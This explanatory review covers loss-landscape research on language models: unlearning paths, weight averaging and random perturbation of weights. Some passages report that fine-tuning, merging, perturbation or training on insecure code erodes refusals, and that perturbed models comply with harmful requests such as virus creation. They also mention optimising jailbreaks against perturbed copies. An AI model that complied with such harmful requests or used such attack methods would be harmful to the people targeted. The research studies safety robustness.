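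Part of their evidence comes from classifiers trained on the pictures with small boxes that gave away the category, then fine-tuned on pictures without boxes. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned model usually stayed linearly connected to the original and still relied on the box. With a large learning rate, a loss barrier appeared between the two models, and the fine-tuned model stopped relying on the box.

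They also built a fine-tuning method that creates a barrier between the new model and the old one. In one experiment, they replaced the picture behind the box with one from another category. After ordinary fine-tuning with a small learning rate, the model still gave the answer indicated by the box 90.1% of the time. After fine-tuning with the new method, it did so 8.75% of the time, about as often as guessing among ten categories. Accuracy on pictures without boxes was similar, at 75.8% and 74.1%. But the new method also directly trains the model to represent pictures similarly with and without boxes, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the barrier alone.

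The conjecture is hard to apply in practice because a barrier that remains after matching may only mean that the search for an alignment failed. In that case, the barrier is not evidence about the models' mechanisms.

Lubana and colleagues explicitly do not claim the converse, that two models joined by a straight line of low loss must share a mechanism. A linear model is a counterexample. Let the output be w₁ times a measure of shape plus w₂ times a measure of background, and suppose the two measures are always equal in the training data. The weights (1, 0) use only shape, and the weights (0, 1) use only background. Every weighted average of the two also fits the data perfectly, so there is no barrier between them, but changing the background affects only the second model. Lubana and colleagues regard such cases as exceptional and expect them only when the two mechanisms are about equally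 complex.

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two models use different mechanisms if there is a barrier on the straight line between them that no symmetry would remove. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, cite them for the converse and infer that several methods for removing knowledge from a model share internal mechanisms, because straight lines between the resulting models are smooth on some scores. The conjecture doesn't support that inference. Cheng and Amiri also find barriers between most of these models and models retrained without the unwanted data. If no symmetry would remove those barriers, the conjecture does suggest that the mechanisms differ.

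### One smooth path through unlearned models

Cheng and Amiri also provide some of the clearest evidence that models in the same region can behave very differently. They study unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. The examples to be forgotten are called the forget set, and the rest are called the retain set. Ideally, the resulting model resembles one trained only on the retain set.

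One study ran an unlearning method twice on the same trained model, with different random seeds. It connected the two resulting models by a straight line or by a quadratic curve with a trained midpoint, and tested 16 evenly spaced models along the path. The study counts a path as smooth if, compared with its ends, the loss on the retain set does not suddenly rise and the loss on the forget set does not suddenly fall.

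The most striking case used news articles from *MUSE* (2024), a benchmark for unlearning in language models. The unlearning method, RMU, disrupts a model's internal representations of the text to be forgotten. Cheng and Amiri tracked four scores.

| Score | What it measures | Desired value | Along the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim memorisation | Word overlap between the model's continuation of a forgotten article and the real continuation | Low | Barely changes |
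| Knowledge of the forget set | Word overlap between the model's answers to questions about forgotten articles and the correct answers | Low | Barely changes |
| Knowledge of the retain set | The same for articles the model should still know | High | Barely changes |
| Privacy leakage | Whether an attacker can tell that the model once trained on the forgotten articles | Near 0 | Ranges from −100 to +100 |

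The privacy score depends on an attack called Min-K% Prob, which looks at the words in a text that the model found least likely. A text from the training data usually contains fewer very surprising words than a new one. Testers run the attack on forgotten articles and on similar articles that the model never saw, then compute an AUC. Here that is the chance that a randomly chosen forgotten article looks less familiar to the model than a randomly chosen unseen one. If the attack cannot tell the two groups apart, the AUC is 0.5. The score compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, in the form given in *GROM* (2026):

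PrivLeak = 100 × (AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the retrained model) / AUC of the retrained model.

If the retrained model's AUC is 0.5, a score of −100 means that the unlearned model's AUC is 0. Every forgotten article then still looks more familiar than every unseen one, so an attacker can pick out the old training data. A score of +100 means that the AUC is 1, because unlearning has gone too far and every forgotten article looks less familiar than every unseen one. Both extremes reveal which articles the developer tried to remove. Extreme scores also occur outside this path, and *GROM* reports values above 100 for two other unlearning methods on the same news collection.

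The other three scores can stay flat during such swings because they depend on what the model writes, while the attack depends on small differences in probability. Suppose the attack gives unseen articles surprise scores between 2.9 and 3.1. If all the forgotten articles score 2.8, PrivLeak is −100, and if they all score 3.2, it is +100. A shift that small can leave the model's answers unchanged. The definition of a smooth path also allows it, because it sets a minimum for the loss on the forget set but no maximum, whereas good privacy requires a loss that is neither too low nor too high.

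*EvoMU* (2026) warns that the attack's results can vary greatly with the sample of articles, so any single value is uncertain, although using the same articles for every model on the path should make sampling a less likely cause of large swings between them. Cheng and Amiri also report that RMU can produce smooth paths between models that both unlearned poorly, so a path may be flat only because little was removed at either end. In their experiments on scale, the largest barrier fell from 18.1 for a one-billion-weight model with a small forget set to 0.0 for an eight-billion-weight model with a forget set ten times as large, but the smoother paths came with worse unlearning.

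The mismatch was different for a classifier of drug interactions. Accuracy on the forget set was stable along the path, but accuracy on the retain set and on test data varied substantially. The loss on the retain set would probably have revealed this, so the example mainly shows the danger of defining the region by a single score. The privacy result is more troubling because the scores that stayed flat in that case covered both forgetting and retention.

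Different behaviours can also change at different points on the same line. When Cheng and Amiri moved in a straight line from the original model's weights to those of an unlearned one, the model stopped reproducing the passages it was meant to forget before it stopped answering questions about them. For much of the way, it behaved almost like the original.

### Disagreement within a region and between runs

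Nearby models may still be more alike than models from separate training runs. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) tested this with image classifiers, using several methods to sample networks around one trained network. It measured how much the samples' predictions disagreed with one another, and did the same for networks from independent runs. The measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all predictions are identical.

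Classifiers from independent training runs on CIFAR-10 disagreed by 0.384 when tested on photographs of house numbers, which they had never seen in training. Checkpoints from one run disagreed by 0.153, and samples taken in random directions from one network disagreed by 0.155. Gaussian samples based on how much each weight had varied late in training disagreed by only 0.034. So models from the neighbourhood of one network disagreed at most about 40% as much as models from independent runs.

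These results apply to local neighbourhoods, not whole connected regions. Fort and colleagues also built a curved low-loss path between two independently trained networks. Accuracy stayed nearly constant along the path, but the predictions changed from one end to the other.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, extended the comparison to language models. They averaged the log probabilities of several models and turned the result back into probabilities to get a combined prediction. Their measure of disagreement, called the spread, is the models' average loss minus the loss of this combined prediction. It is zero if the models agree exactly.

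They trained small models that predict text character by character and made copies at various points in training, which then saw the remaining data in different orders. If b is the amount of training before the copying and T is the total, the share of the independent-run spread that the copies lost was approximately

0.857 × (b/T)^0.445.

By this formula, copies made halfway through training lose about 63% of the spread, and copies made after 90% of training lose about 82%. Copies made after 3% would lose about 18%.

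The formula has no threshold at which copies suddenly start to agree. Linear connectivity, by contrast, appeared after about 3% of training for one small image classifier in experiments by Frankle and colleagues. Nobody has shown that the formula holds for that classifier, but if it did, two copies could be linearly connected and still disagree more than 80% as much as independent runs do.

Models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, stayed closer still. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues made pairs this way from a late checkpoint, and the pairs' spread was between a quarter and a half that of ordinary copies from the same checkpoint. Many methods that estimate a model's uncertainty by sampling around one solution will therefore miss most of the disagreement that retraining would reveal.

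Independent runs do not simply grow more alike as their losses fall. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million weights, using five seeds at each size. They measured the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models' predictions for the next token, meaning the next word or piece of a word. The loss fell throughout training, but the divergence went through four phases:

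- Until about step 16, all models gave nearly equal probability to every token, so they disagreed little.
- From step 16 to 256, they learned how common each token is and became much more alike.
- From step 256 to 2,000, they began to use the surrounding text, each in its own way, and rapidly grew apart.
- After step 2,000, they slowly became more alike again, and the larger models did so faster.

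The smallest models never recovered much of their agreement and ended training about as far apart as they started. Agreement also depended on the token being predicted. The models agreed well on common tokens and on function words such as "the", and less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they disagreed more at the end of training than before it began. This is what one would expect if the average loss constrains the models' predictions, since common tokens contribute most to that average.

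Disagreement between models shrinks only slowly as they get larger. Across the model families that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied, the spread was proportional to the number of weights raised to a power between −0.08 and −0.20, so models with ten times as many weights would have 17% to 37% less spread.

### Safety scores from one recipe

Changing the random seed can affect how safely a fine-tuned model behaves. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two language models on two collections of harmless instructions, repeating each run with five seeds. They then gave each model 440 unsafe requests from a benchmark called SORRY-Bench and recorded the share it fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with a billion weights after four passes through the data, this share was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with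 another, a difference of about 40 requests.

Part of this gap is probably noise in the test, because the models chose their words partly at random. If each answer were an independent coin flip with a 78% chance of compliance, five tests of one unchanged model would typically span four or five percentage points. Fraser and colleagues also picked out this gap as the widest among many. But some variation between seeds remained when they turned off the randomness. In every case, fine-tuning made the model substantially more harmful, though the exact size of the increase depended on the run.

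An average can also hide which requests succeed. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that models trained the same way can fail on different adversarial prompts.

### Which behaviours follow the loss

The loss best predicts behaviours that contribute heavily to it, such as next-word prediction on common text. The same should be true of behaviours that training directly rewards. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tests one such behaviour. The researchers trained models to answer in French, German or Spanish in two ways, from example answers and by imitating a prompted model. At the midpoint of the straight line between the two trained states, the rate of answers in the target language was above 0.87 in all 33 cases. Moving the same distance in a random direction did not preserve the behaviour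 in any of them.

The strategies models use on unusual inputs are harder to predict. In the text classifiers, barriers in ordinary loss separated two strategies. A barrier between models is therefore a good reason to check whether they behave differently, but they may differ even without one. Behaviour also becomes harder to predict on inputs further from the training data. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement between models could be several times higher on specialised material, such as chess games and chemical formulas, than on ordinary text.

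The loss is least useful for judging properties that hardly affect it, such as privacy leakage or the response to a rare harmful request. For these, it makes sense to define the basin by the behaviour itself, measuring the refusal rate or the privacy score at many points along a path between two models. Measurements at only the two ends can miss large changes in between, even when the loss stays flat.

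## Why does averaging the weights of several models work?

Weight averaging makes a new model by taking the mean of several models' weights, number by number. If a weight is 0.2 in one model and 0.4 in another, it becomes 0.3 in the average. The result is a point between the original models, and developers often release it. It is no larger or slower than the originals. Whether it works depends mainly on how the originals are related.

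- **Checkpoints of one run.** In 2018 Pavel Izmailov and colleagues averaged checkpoints from late in a single training run and reached solutions that generalised better.
- **Fine-tuned copies of one base.** In 2022 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues averaged copies of a pretrained model that they had fine-tuned with different settings. The average, which they called a model soup, was more accurate and robust.
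- **Independently trained models.** This usually fails. In experiments from *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), averages of separately pretrained language models scored close to random guessing. Averages of models from continued pretraining worked well, slightly beating ensembles, which run every model and combine the predictions.

The first two kinds don't require aligning symmetries because the models share most of their training history. *Altair-Nidhogg* (Khan, R and P, 2026) fine-tuned a small model that answers multiple-choice questions, which changed its weights by only 0.44% of their overall size. After such a small change, each neuron probably still does much the same job in every copy. Neurons in independently trained models don't correspond in this way unless symmetry matching aligns them.

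### The middle of the bowl

Suppose the loss around a solution is a bowl, x² for a single weight x. Two models on opposite sides, at 1 and −1, each have a loss of 1, and their average, at 0, has a loss of zero. In a quadratic bowl with any number of weights, the loss at the midpoint of θ₁ and θ₂ is

½·(L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)) − ⅛·(θ₁ − θ₂)ᵀH(θ₁ − θ₂),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how steep the bowl is in each direction. The gain from averaging therefore grows with the distance between the models and with the steepness of the bowl along the line joining them.

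The formula compares the averaged model's loss with the mean loss of its members, not with the loss of the best one. Models at 1 and 3 have losses of 1 and 9. Their average, at 2, has a loss of 4, which is better than the mean of 5 but worse than the first model's loss. *Temporal Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result on a test of tracking objects' states in videos. The best single model scored 36.48%, while an average of runs that differed only in their random seed scored 36.08%. An average of runs trained on different kinds of question scored 37.12%.

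Training noise puts checkpoints on different sides of the bowl. At a constant learning rate (the number that scales every update), it keeps the weights moving around the bottom without settling. If K checkpoints were scattered independently around the bottom of a quadratic bowl, the expected excess loss of their averaged weights would be 1/K that of a single checkpoint. Checkpoints from one run are not independent, so the gain is smaller.

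*WSM* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the loss landscape to a canyon with a river at the bottom. If the loss is 10x² + 0.1y², x runs across the canyon and y runs along it. A checkpoint at (0.3, 2) has a loss of 1.3, and a later one at (−0.3, 1) has a loss of 1.0. Their average, (0, 1.5), has a loss of 0.225, because the checkpoints are on opposite sides of the canyon and their x values cancel out. But the average is not as far along the river as the later checkpoint, which is a reason to give recent checkpoints more weight.

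Gueta and colleagues similarly suggest that fine-tuning often stops near the edge of a good region of weight space, and that models closer to the centre are better. When they averaged the weights of fine-tuned models, the result was at least as good a starting point for further fine-tuning as the original pretrained model on 11 of 12 datasets.

### Averaging as learning-rate decay

The usual way to stop the bouncing is learning-rate decay, which shrinks the updates towards the end of training. Tian and colleagues show how averaging can imitate it. Let θ₀ be the weights at some moment, and let g₁ to g₄ be the total changes over the next four stretches of training, with a checkpoint saved after each. The checkpoints are

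- θ₁ = θ₀ − g₁
- θ₂ = θ₀ − g₁ − g₂
- θ₃ = θ₀ − g₁ − g₂ − g₃
- θ₄ = θ₀ − g₁ − g₂ − g₃ − g₄

All four contain g₁, three contain g₂, two contain g₃ and one contains g₄. Their equal average is therefore

θ₀ − g₁ − ¾·g₂ − ½·g₃ − ¼·g₄.

The four updates have weights 1, ¾, ½ and ¼, as if the learning rate had fallen linearly. Other averages imitate other schedules. If checkpoint j has weight c_j, then update i has weight w_i = c_i + c_(i+1) + … up to the last checkpoint. For example, checkpoint weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 multiply the updates by 1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, like a learning rate that stays high for longer and then drops. The checkpoint weights that imitate a chosen schedule are c_j = w_j − w_(j+1).

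The algebra is exact, but it uses the updates from the undecayed run. With real decay, the weights would differ after the first reduced update, and so would the later gradients. Suppose one weight has its best value at 0 and every full-size update overshoots, taking x to −0.8x. Starting from 1, the next four checkpoints are −0.8, 0.64, −0.51 and 0.41, and their average is about −0.07. If the updates after the first really shrink to ¾, ½ and ¼ of their full size, training ends at about 0.015. The two results differ, though both are much closer to 0 than the last undecayed checkpoint.

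Tian and colleagues compared checkpoint averaging with learning-rate decay on Ling-mini, a language model with 16.3 billion weights. They started from a checkpoint trained on 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, then trained two branches on another 400 billion high-quality tokens. They decayed the learning rate as usual in one branch, and in the other they kept it constant and averaged the checkpoints. The averaged model scored 63.95 across their benchmarks, compared with 62.67 for the decayed model. Its lead was larger on a mathematics test (2.7 points) and a coding test (2.4 points). After both models received the same instruction tuning, the averaged model still led by 1.2 points.

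Some of this lead may come from selection, because the researchers tried several lengths of averaging and compared the best checkpoint from each method. Earlier in pretraining, without the high-quality data, averaging roughly matched decay. Combining them brought no further gain, which fits the idea that they have the same effect. The averaged model had better benchmark scores but a slightly higher loss than the decayed one (0.697 against 0.675), so which is nearer the middle of the basin depends on whether we define the basin by loss or by benchmark scores.

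*ScheduleFree+* (Defazio, 2026) builds averaging into training. The method computes each gradient at a point that is typically 90% running average and 10% latest weights, and returns the average as the finished model. For a model with 500 million weights and 1,000 training tokens per weight, it reached the same loss as the best decay schedule in 31% less time. In runs with 20 to 100 tokens per weight, it had no advantage in final loss.

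### Released models that no optimizer visited

Several developers now release averaged models. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the Korean company SKT released a base model that is a weighted average of the last six pretraining checkpoints, spaced about 1.6 billion tokens apart. SKT gave recent checkpoints more weight and found the average stronger than any of the six. The 7-billion-weight model in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) is an average of three copies trained on the same late-stage data in different orders, and the larger models are averages of four. The model released with *Limite 1B* (2026) is the average of three runs that started from one checkpoint and differed in data order and learning-rate settings.

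Other developers average partway through training. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports merging two runs of its 32-billion-weight model with different seeds, which improved mathematics scores by 2.9 and 1.6 points over the separate runs, and then training the result further. But averaging is not always worth it. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports small gains from merging checkpoints, but the developers kept an unmerged one as their main base model.

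A.X K2's developers computed the weights of its released base model by averaging checkpoints, so no training step produced those exact weights. Averaging five or seven checkpoints instead would have given slightly different ones. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a model's identity comes from the exact point where training stopped.

An average can also differ from all its members in ways that don't show up in its scores. Defazio points out that training at a constant learning rate tends to hold the weights near the surface of a sphere, and an average of points on a sphere lies inside it. In one of Defazio's runs, the size of the averaged weights fell by roughly half before it stabilised. Many layers feed into a normalisation step that cancels the size of their weights, so shrinking those weights doesn't change the model's output. But under plain gradient descent, halving the weights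 of such a layer quadruples its effective learning rate. An average may therefore respond more strongly to further training than its members. The effect should be much smaller for checkpoints as close together as A.X K2's.

### The directions an average tests

A successful average is evidence about very few directions in weight space. Four models span at most three dimensions, however many weights they have, and all their weighted averages lie inside a tetrahedron with the models at its corners. We would expect a low loss at the centre if the loss were convex there, meaning that the loss along a line between any two points never rises above a straight-line blend of the losses at its ends. Low losses at many points inside the tetrahedron would be stronger evidence of convexity. Neither result would be evidence about the billions of other directions in a large language model's weight space.

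Averaging can work even when the loss rises steeply in other directions. Suppose the loss is x² + 1000z² and two models sit at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Their average has a loss of 0, but moving it by 0.1 in the z direction raises the loss to 10. The worst-case directions that Chen and colleagues found around language models could also exist around averaged models. The directions between trained models are also unrepresentative, because training brought every model to a low loss.

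Even within the tested dimensions, the good region can end soon beyond the models being averaged. Gueta and colleagues found good models between fine-tuned ones, but performance could worsen quickly beyond them. Khan and colleagues trained four specialists by adding different kinds of examples to the data for a general model. The average of the four was 1.7 percentage points more accurate on general questions than the general model. When they instead added all four specialists' full weight changes to the general model, the result lay outside the tetrahedron formed by the specialists, and general accuracy fell by 9 points.

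A modest loss barrier doesn't guarantee a good average either. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen 3.5 on mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual tasks and safety. Even when they trained each of these experts for five times the duration that minimized its own validation loss, the average barrier between pairs stayed below 0.35. But at four billion weights per model, the plain average of the five experts scored only 20.3% in mathematics, down from 64.8% when the experts had trained briefly. They conclude that the experts stayed in one basin and that noise specific to each expert spoiled the average. A barrier of 0.35 still multiplies perplexity by about 1.4, so that basin is not very flat.

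### Which behaviours survive averaging

If four specialist models start from the same model, averaging their weights keeps a quarter of each one's change from that model. An ability they all share is likely to survive, but an ability that only one has depends on a quarter of the weight change that produced it. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the average kept 52% of the specialists' gains on their own skills, with an uncertainty range of 38% to 64%, while general accuracy rose slightly.

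One specialist learned to resist injected instructions, meaning text inside the input that names a wrong answer. It got nine more of 106 test cases right than the general model, but the averaged model kept only four of those nine. These numbers are too small for a precise estimate, but a test of general accuracy would have missed the loss. Models trained on all the data together kept more than 100% of the gains, so the four skills were compatible. Doubling the strength of each specialist's change raised the share of gains kept to 75%, with general accuracy still slightly higher than the general model's.

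A similar dilution may have occurred in *Command A* (2025), a language model from the company Cohere. Its developers merged six experts, including one for safety, after supervised training and again after reinforcement learning. The final model nearly matched the code expert on a basic Python test (86.2% versus 87.0%) but scored lower on translating the old programming language COBOL into Python (55.7% versus 64.6%). Further training after the second merge also changed the model, so averaging may not explain the whole difference.

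The method of combining the models matters too. The table shows Kozodoi and colleagues' results for models with four billion weights, with each expert trained until its own validation loss was lowest. Accuracy is the mean over the four areas other than safety, and refusal is the share of HarmBench's harmful requests that the model declined.

| Method | How it combines the experts | Accuracy | Refusal |
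|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging | Equal mean of all five | 48.1% | 25.5% |
| Greedy soup | Adds an expert only if a validation score improves | 56.3% | 23.0% |
| Task arithmetic | Adds the experts' changes, scaled by a chosen factor | 58.2% | 42.0% |
| TIES | Drops small changes, then averages those that agree in sign | 51.1% | 53.5% |

A developer choosing between greedy soup and TIES by accuracy would pick greedy soup, which refuses less than half as often. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that greedy soup may leave out the safety expert because including it lowers the validation score. They don't report the safety expert's own refusal rate, so the table does not show how much of its behaviour each method lost.

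Averaging can also keep one safety behaviour and destroy another. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a small Gemma model to refuse harmful requests and another to grade how harmful medical requests are on a four-level scale. The first refused 88.0% of adversarial requests, and the second graded 77.0% of requests correctly. An equal average of the two models still refused 81.1% but graded only 12.7% correctly, worse than guessing. The two changes to the weights were almost perpendicular, so they did not simply cancel. The refusal change was four to five times as large in each layer, and the researchers think this is why it dominated. Matching the amount of training data made the two changes closer in size, but the average still graded only 10.5% correctly. The researchers did not measure the models' general ability.

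Averaging an instruction-tuned model with its own base can also weaken safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, fell towards the base model's level as the base's share grew. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, as expected if both models already had the knowledge. The researchers argue that any such mixture must be at least as safe as the base model. Their measurements are consistent with this, but averaging does not guarantee it, because two models can share a behaviour that their average lacks, as the earlier network with two neurons side by side showed. This is much less likely when one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other.

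## What happens to a model's behaviour when its weights are randomly perturbed?

Random perturbation moves a model's weights in directions chosen independently of training, unlike weight averaging, which only moves them between trained models. A researcher adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every weight, runs a benchmark on the noisy copy, then repeats the test with fresh noise added to the original weights. Trying several values of σ shows roughly how far the weights can move from their stored values before a behaviour changes.

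### How far the noise moves a model

Adding a little noise to every weight can move the weight vector a long distance. The distance between two weight vectors is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their weights. If the squared change to each weight averages σ², the sum over d weights is close to dσ², and the distance is close to σ√d. For a model with 7.6 billion weights and σ = 0.003, √d is about 87,200 and the distance is about 260.

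With so many weights, chance variations in this distance almost cancel out. Nearly all the noisy copies lie within 0.01 of the same distance, so they form a thin shell around the original. Any two copies have moved in almost perpendicular directions, so they are about 370 apart, which is further than either is from the original.

Along any single direction chosen in advance, however, the noise typically moves the model by only σ, which is 0.003, compared with a total distance of 260. A model can therefore tolerate random noise even if moving the same distance in one particular direction would greatly increase its loss. Suppose a network has a million weights and its loss is 500x² for one weight x plus 0.0005y² for each of the others. Noise with σ = 0.01 moves the network a distance of about 10 and raises the loss by about 0.1 on average. Moving the same distance along x alone raises the loss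 by 50,000. In any quadratic bowl, the increase along the steepest direction divided by the average increase from noise equals the largest curvature divided by the average curvature.

### The safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested how random perturbation affects refusals in four openly available chat models with seven or eight billion weights (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna). They moved each model's weights step by step along a random direction, scaled so that a step of 0.1 changed every layer by 10% of its size. Because of this scaling, multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant cannot distort the result. At each step they gave the model 80 harmful requests from AdvBench and recorded the attack success rate, which is the share of requests the model did not refuse.

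Peng and colleagues randomly perturbed the weights of four language models. All four kept refusing harmful requests while their weights stayed near the original values, but abruptly became unsafe further out. The researchers called the safe region a safety basin. It was wider for the Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights than for the one with seven billion.

The researchers detected refusals by looking for stock phrases, so they counted nonsense as a successful attack. Llama 2 did produce nonsense at the far ends of the range, where each layer had changed by half its size. But part of the drop in refusals was a real loss of safety. At −0.25 along one direction, the model solved a simple arithmetic problem and offered guidelines for creating computer viruses. At +0.25, it refused the virus request but responded that the arithmetic problem was unclear. The region where it refused therefore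 had different boundaries from the region where it could do arithmetic.

Peng and colleagues scored each basin with VISAGE, the average of 100 minus the attack success rate (in per cent) over steps between −0.5 and 0.5. The average leaves out points where every attack succeeds. If five copies have attack success rates of 0, 0, 20, 100 and 100, the score is the mean of 100, 100 and 80, or about 93. VISAGE therefore measures average depth, so a narrow basin can score as well as a wide one. The researchers suggest measuring width separately in future work.

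With a standard set of instructions, the VISAGE scores were 90.4 for Llama 3, 85.3 for Llama 2, 82.0 for Mistral and 77.4 for Vicuna. Without perturbation, the four models differed little, with attack success rates between 0.2% and 2.5% on the full set of 520 requests. Peng and colleagues argue that VISAGE predicts how well safety survives fine-tuning, based on a comparison of two models. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, the attack success rate was 85.2% for Llama 2 and 89.2% for Vicuna. Two models are too few to establish the relationship, and Vicuna's score is 73.3 rather than 77.4 in a separate table, so differences of a few points may not mean much.

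The basin also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Removing this prompt lowered the VISAGE score of an earlier Mistral model from 74.1 to 20.8, with no change to the model's weights. A safety claim about a region of weights therefore has to specify the system prompt.

Some behaviours depended much more on the exact weights than refusal did. JailbreakBench, a collection of adversarial prompts, had six meant to work on Llama 2, and four of them did. Slightly perturbed copies resisted some of the same prompts. Six prompts are a very small sample, but the result is plausible, because an attacker who optimises a prompt against one weight vector has no reason to make it work on nearby ones. Peng and colleagues point out that attackers could instead optimise against several perturbed copies at once.

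### A flat floor and a cliff

Chen and colleagues extended the experiment to other abilities. They perturbed instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral and measured general knowledge on MMLU, school mathematics on GSM8K, programming on HumanEval and refusals on AdvBench. For each plot, they drew one random direction and moved the weights both ways along it. A step of size α has the same effect as Gaussian noise with σ = α.

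For Qwen2.5-7B, the refusal score stayed at exactly 1 up to α = 0.001. The mathematics score stayed at 0.84 and the general knowledge score at 0.76 up to α = 0.0015. The table shows more of the curve for programming, with distances calculated for 7.6 billion weights.

| Step α | Distance from the original | Programming score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.001 | 87 | 0.89 |
| 0.002 | 174 | 0.86 |
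| 0.003 | 262 | 0.80 |
| 0.004 | 349 | 0.74 |
| 0.005 | 436 | 0.45 |
| 0.006 | 523 | 0 |

As the random perturbations get larger, a model's performance at first stays level, then declines gradually, and then collapses. The region before the collapse is called the basin, and its width depends on both the ability being tested and the model. In Llama and Qwen, the basin for refusals was as wide as the one for general knowledge, and the one for programming was narrower. In Mistral, the basin for refusals was much narrower than the one for general knowledge. Models that also process images showed the same pattern, with the widest basins for reading text in pictures and narrower ones for visual reasoning and safety.

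Basins also grew with model size. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion weights, had a smooth landscape with no real flat region. The 32-billion-weight model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the seven-billion-weight model's when measured by α, and about four times as wide when measured by distance, because √d also roughly doubles. Peng and colleagues had found the same trend using noise scaled to the size of each layer, so it probably does not come from one way of choosing neighbours.

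The position of the cliff is less certain because the noise scales Chen and colleagues report seem inconsistent. Qwen2.5-7B's programming score falls to zero at σ = 0.006, yet they also print fluent refusals from the same model at σ = 0.01. The position matters because they later use the size of the basin to derive a guarantee about fine-tuning.

### Directions that are not random

Chen and colleagues found the worst-case directions, which ruin all four scores at the smallest step, by optimising a direction of the same length as the random one to do as much damage as possible. They also tested the direction in which fine-tuning moves a model, using models at the same distances along a line from Qwen2.5-7B through a fine-tuned version of it.

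- Towards Qwen's official long-context version, which its developers trained on data similar to the original, the landscape resembled that of a random direction.
- Towards a version fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general set of instructions, the basin was narrower and its walls were steeper.
- Towards a version fine-tuned for ten steps on harmful examples, refusals collapsed quickly, while knowledge, mathematics and programming held up about as well as under random noise.

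These plots extend well beyond the fine-tuned models. The Alpaca run moved the weights by at most 3.14, while the researchers estimated the basin's radius at about 251. Most of the Alpaca curve therefore shows what would happen if the weights moved many times further in the same direction.

Chen and colleagues also used data from Jan Betley and colleagues, who had found that training a model to write insecure code made it give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. They computed the direction in which this training would first push the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, and did the same for training on secure code. Moving the weights in the insecure-code direction made refusals fail after a much smaller change, but general knowledge survived about equally far in both directions. A model can therefore become unsafe while its weights are still well within the region where it remains capable.

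### Why right-or-wrong scores look flat

Weak noise can leave a model's benchmark score unchanged when researchers mark each answer right or wrong, even though it changes the probabilities behind the answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 70% and the only alternative 30%, and always outputs the likelier one. Noise that lowers the 70% to 55% raises the loss on this question from 0.36 to 0.60, but the model still answers correctly. A little more noise can push the probability below 50%, which makes the answer wrong. If the correct answer leads by a wide margin on most questions, the benchmark score stays flat until the noise is strong enough to change many answers at once. If the margins vary widely, the score declines gradually.

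Peng and colleagues earlier found that Llama 2's scores on three MMLU subjects declined gradually, sometimes after peaking slightly away from the original weights, and concluded that basins were unique to safety. Chen and colleagues disagree, and attribute the gradual decline to scoring by likelihood.

They also argue that the floor is more than a threshold effect. If the noise were just too small to change which next word was most likely, every copy inside the basin would produce the same text. They asked Qwen2.5-7B and nine noisy copies for a plan to hack a government database, and had each model always choose its most likely next word. The wording differed between copies, but every copy refused. They call this semantic stability and suggest that it may come from connections between low-loss solutions and from the tendency of training to find flat regions.

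This rules out the simplest version of the threshold explanation, since the noise changed some word choices. But the refusal score has a threshold of its own, because many different sentences count as a refusal. The example also covers only one request. The evidence would be more convincing if the noisy copies' answers also kept their meaning on questions where the original model was close to giving the other answer.

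### Specialists among the neighbours

In March 2026, Gan and Isola described a much more varied neighbourhood. They measured two properties of the noisy copies around a model. The first, solution density, is the probability that a random copy beats the original by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m],

where s is the score on a task, θ is the original weight vector and ε is Gaussian noise, with σ = 0.005 in their measurements. If the original scores 70% and 30 of 500 copies score at least 75%, the estimated density for a margin of five points is 0.06.

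The second property, spectral discordance, measures how much the copies' ranking changes from task to task. The researchers rank all copies by performance on each task, compute the correlation between the rankings for every pair of tasks, and subtract the average correlation from 1. The result is 0 if the copies rank in the same order on every task and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. It can slightly exceed 1, up to 7/6 (about 1.17) for seven tasks, if copies that do well on one task tend to do badly on others.

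Both measures rose with size in Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of perturbed copies that at least matched the original rose from 0% to 64% on GSM8K and from 8% to 60% on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. Gan and Isola concluded that large models are surrounded by a "thicket" of specialists, each better than the original at some tasks and worse at others.

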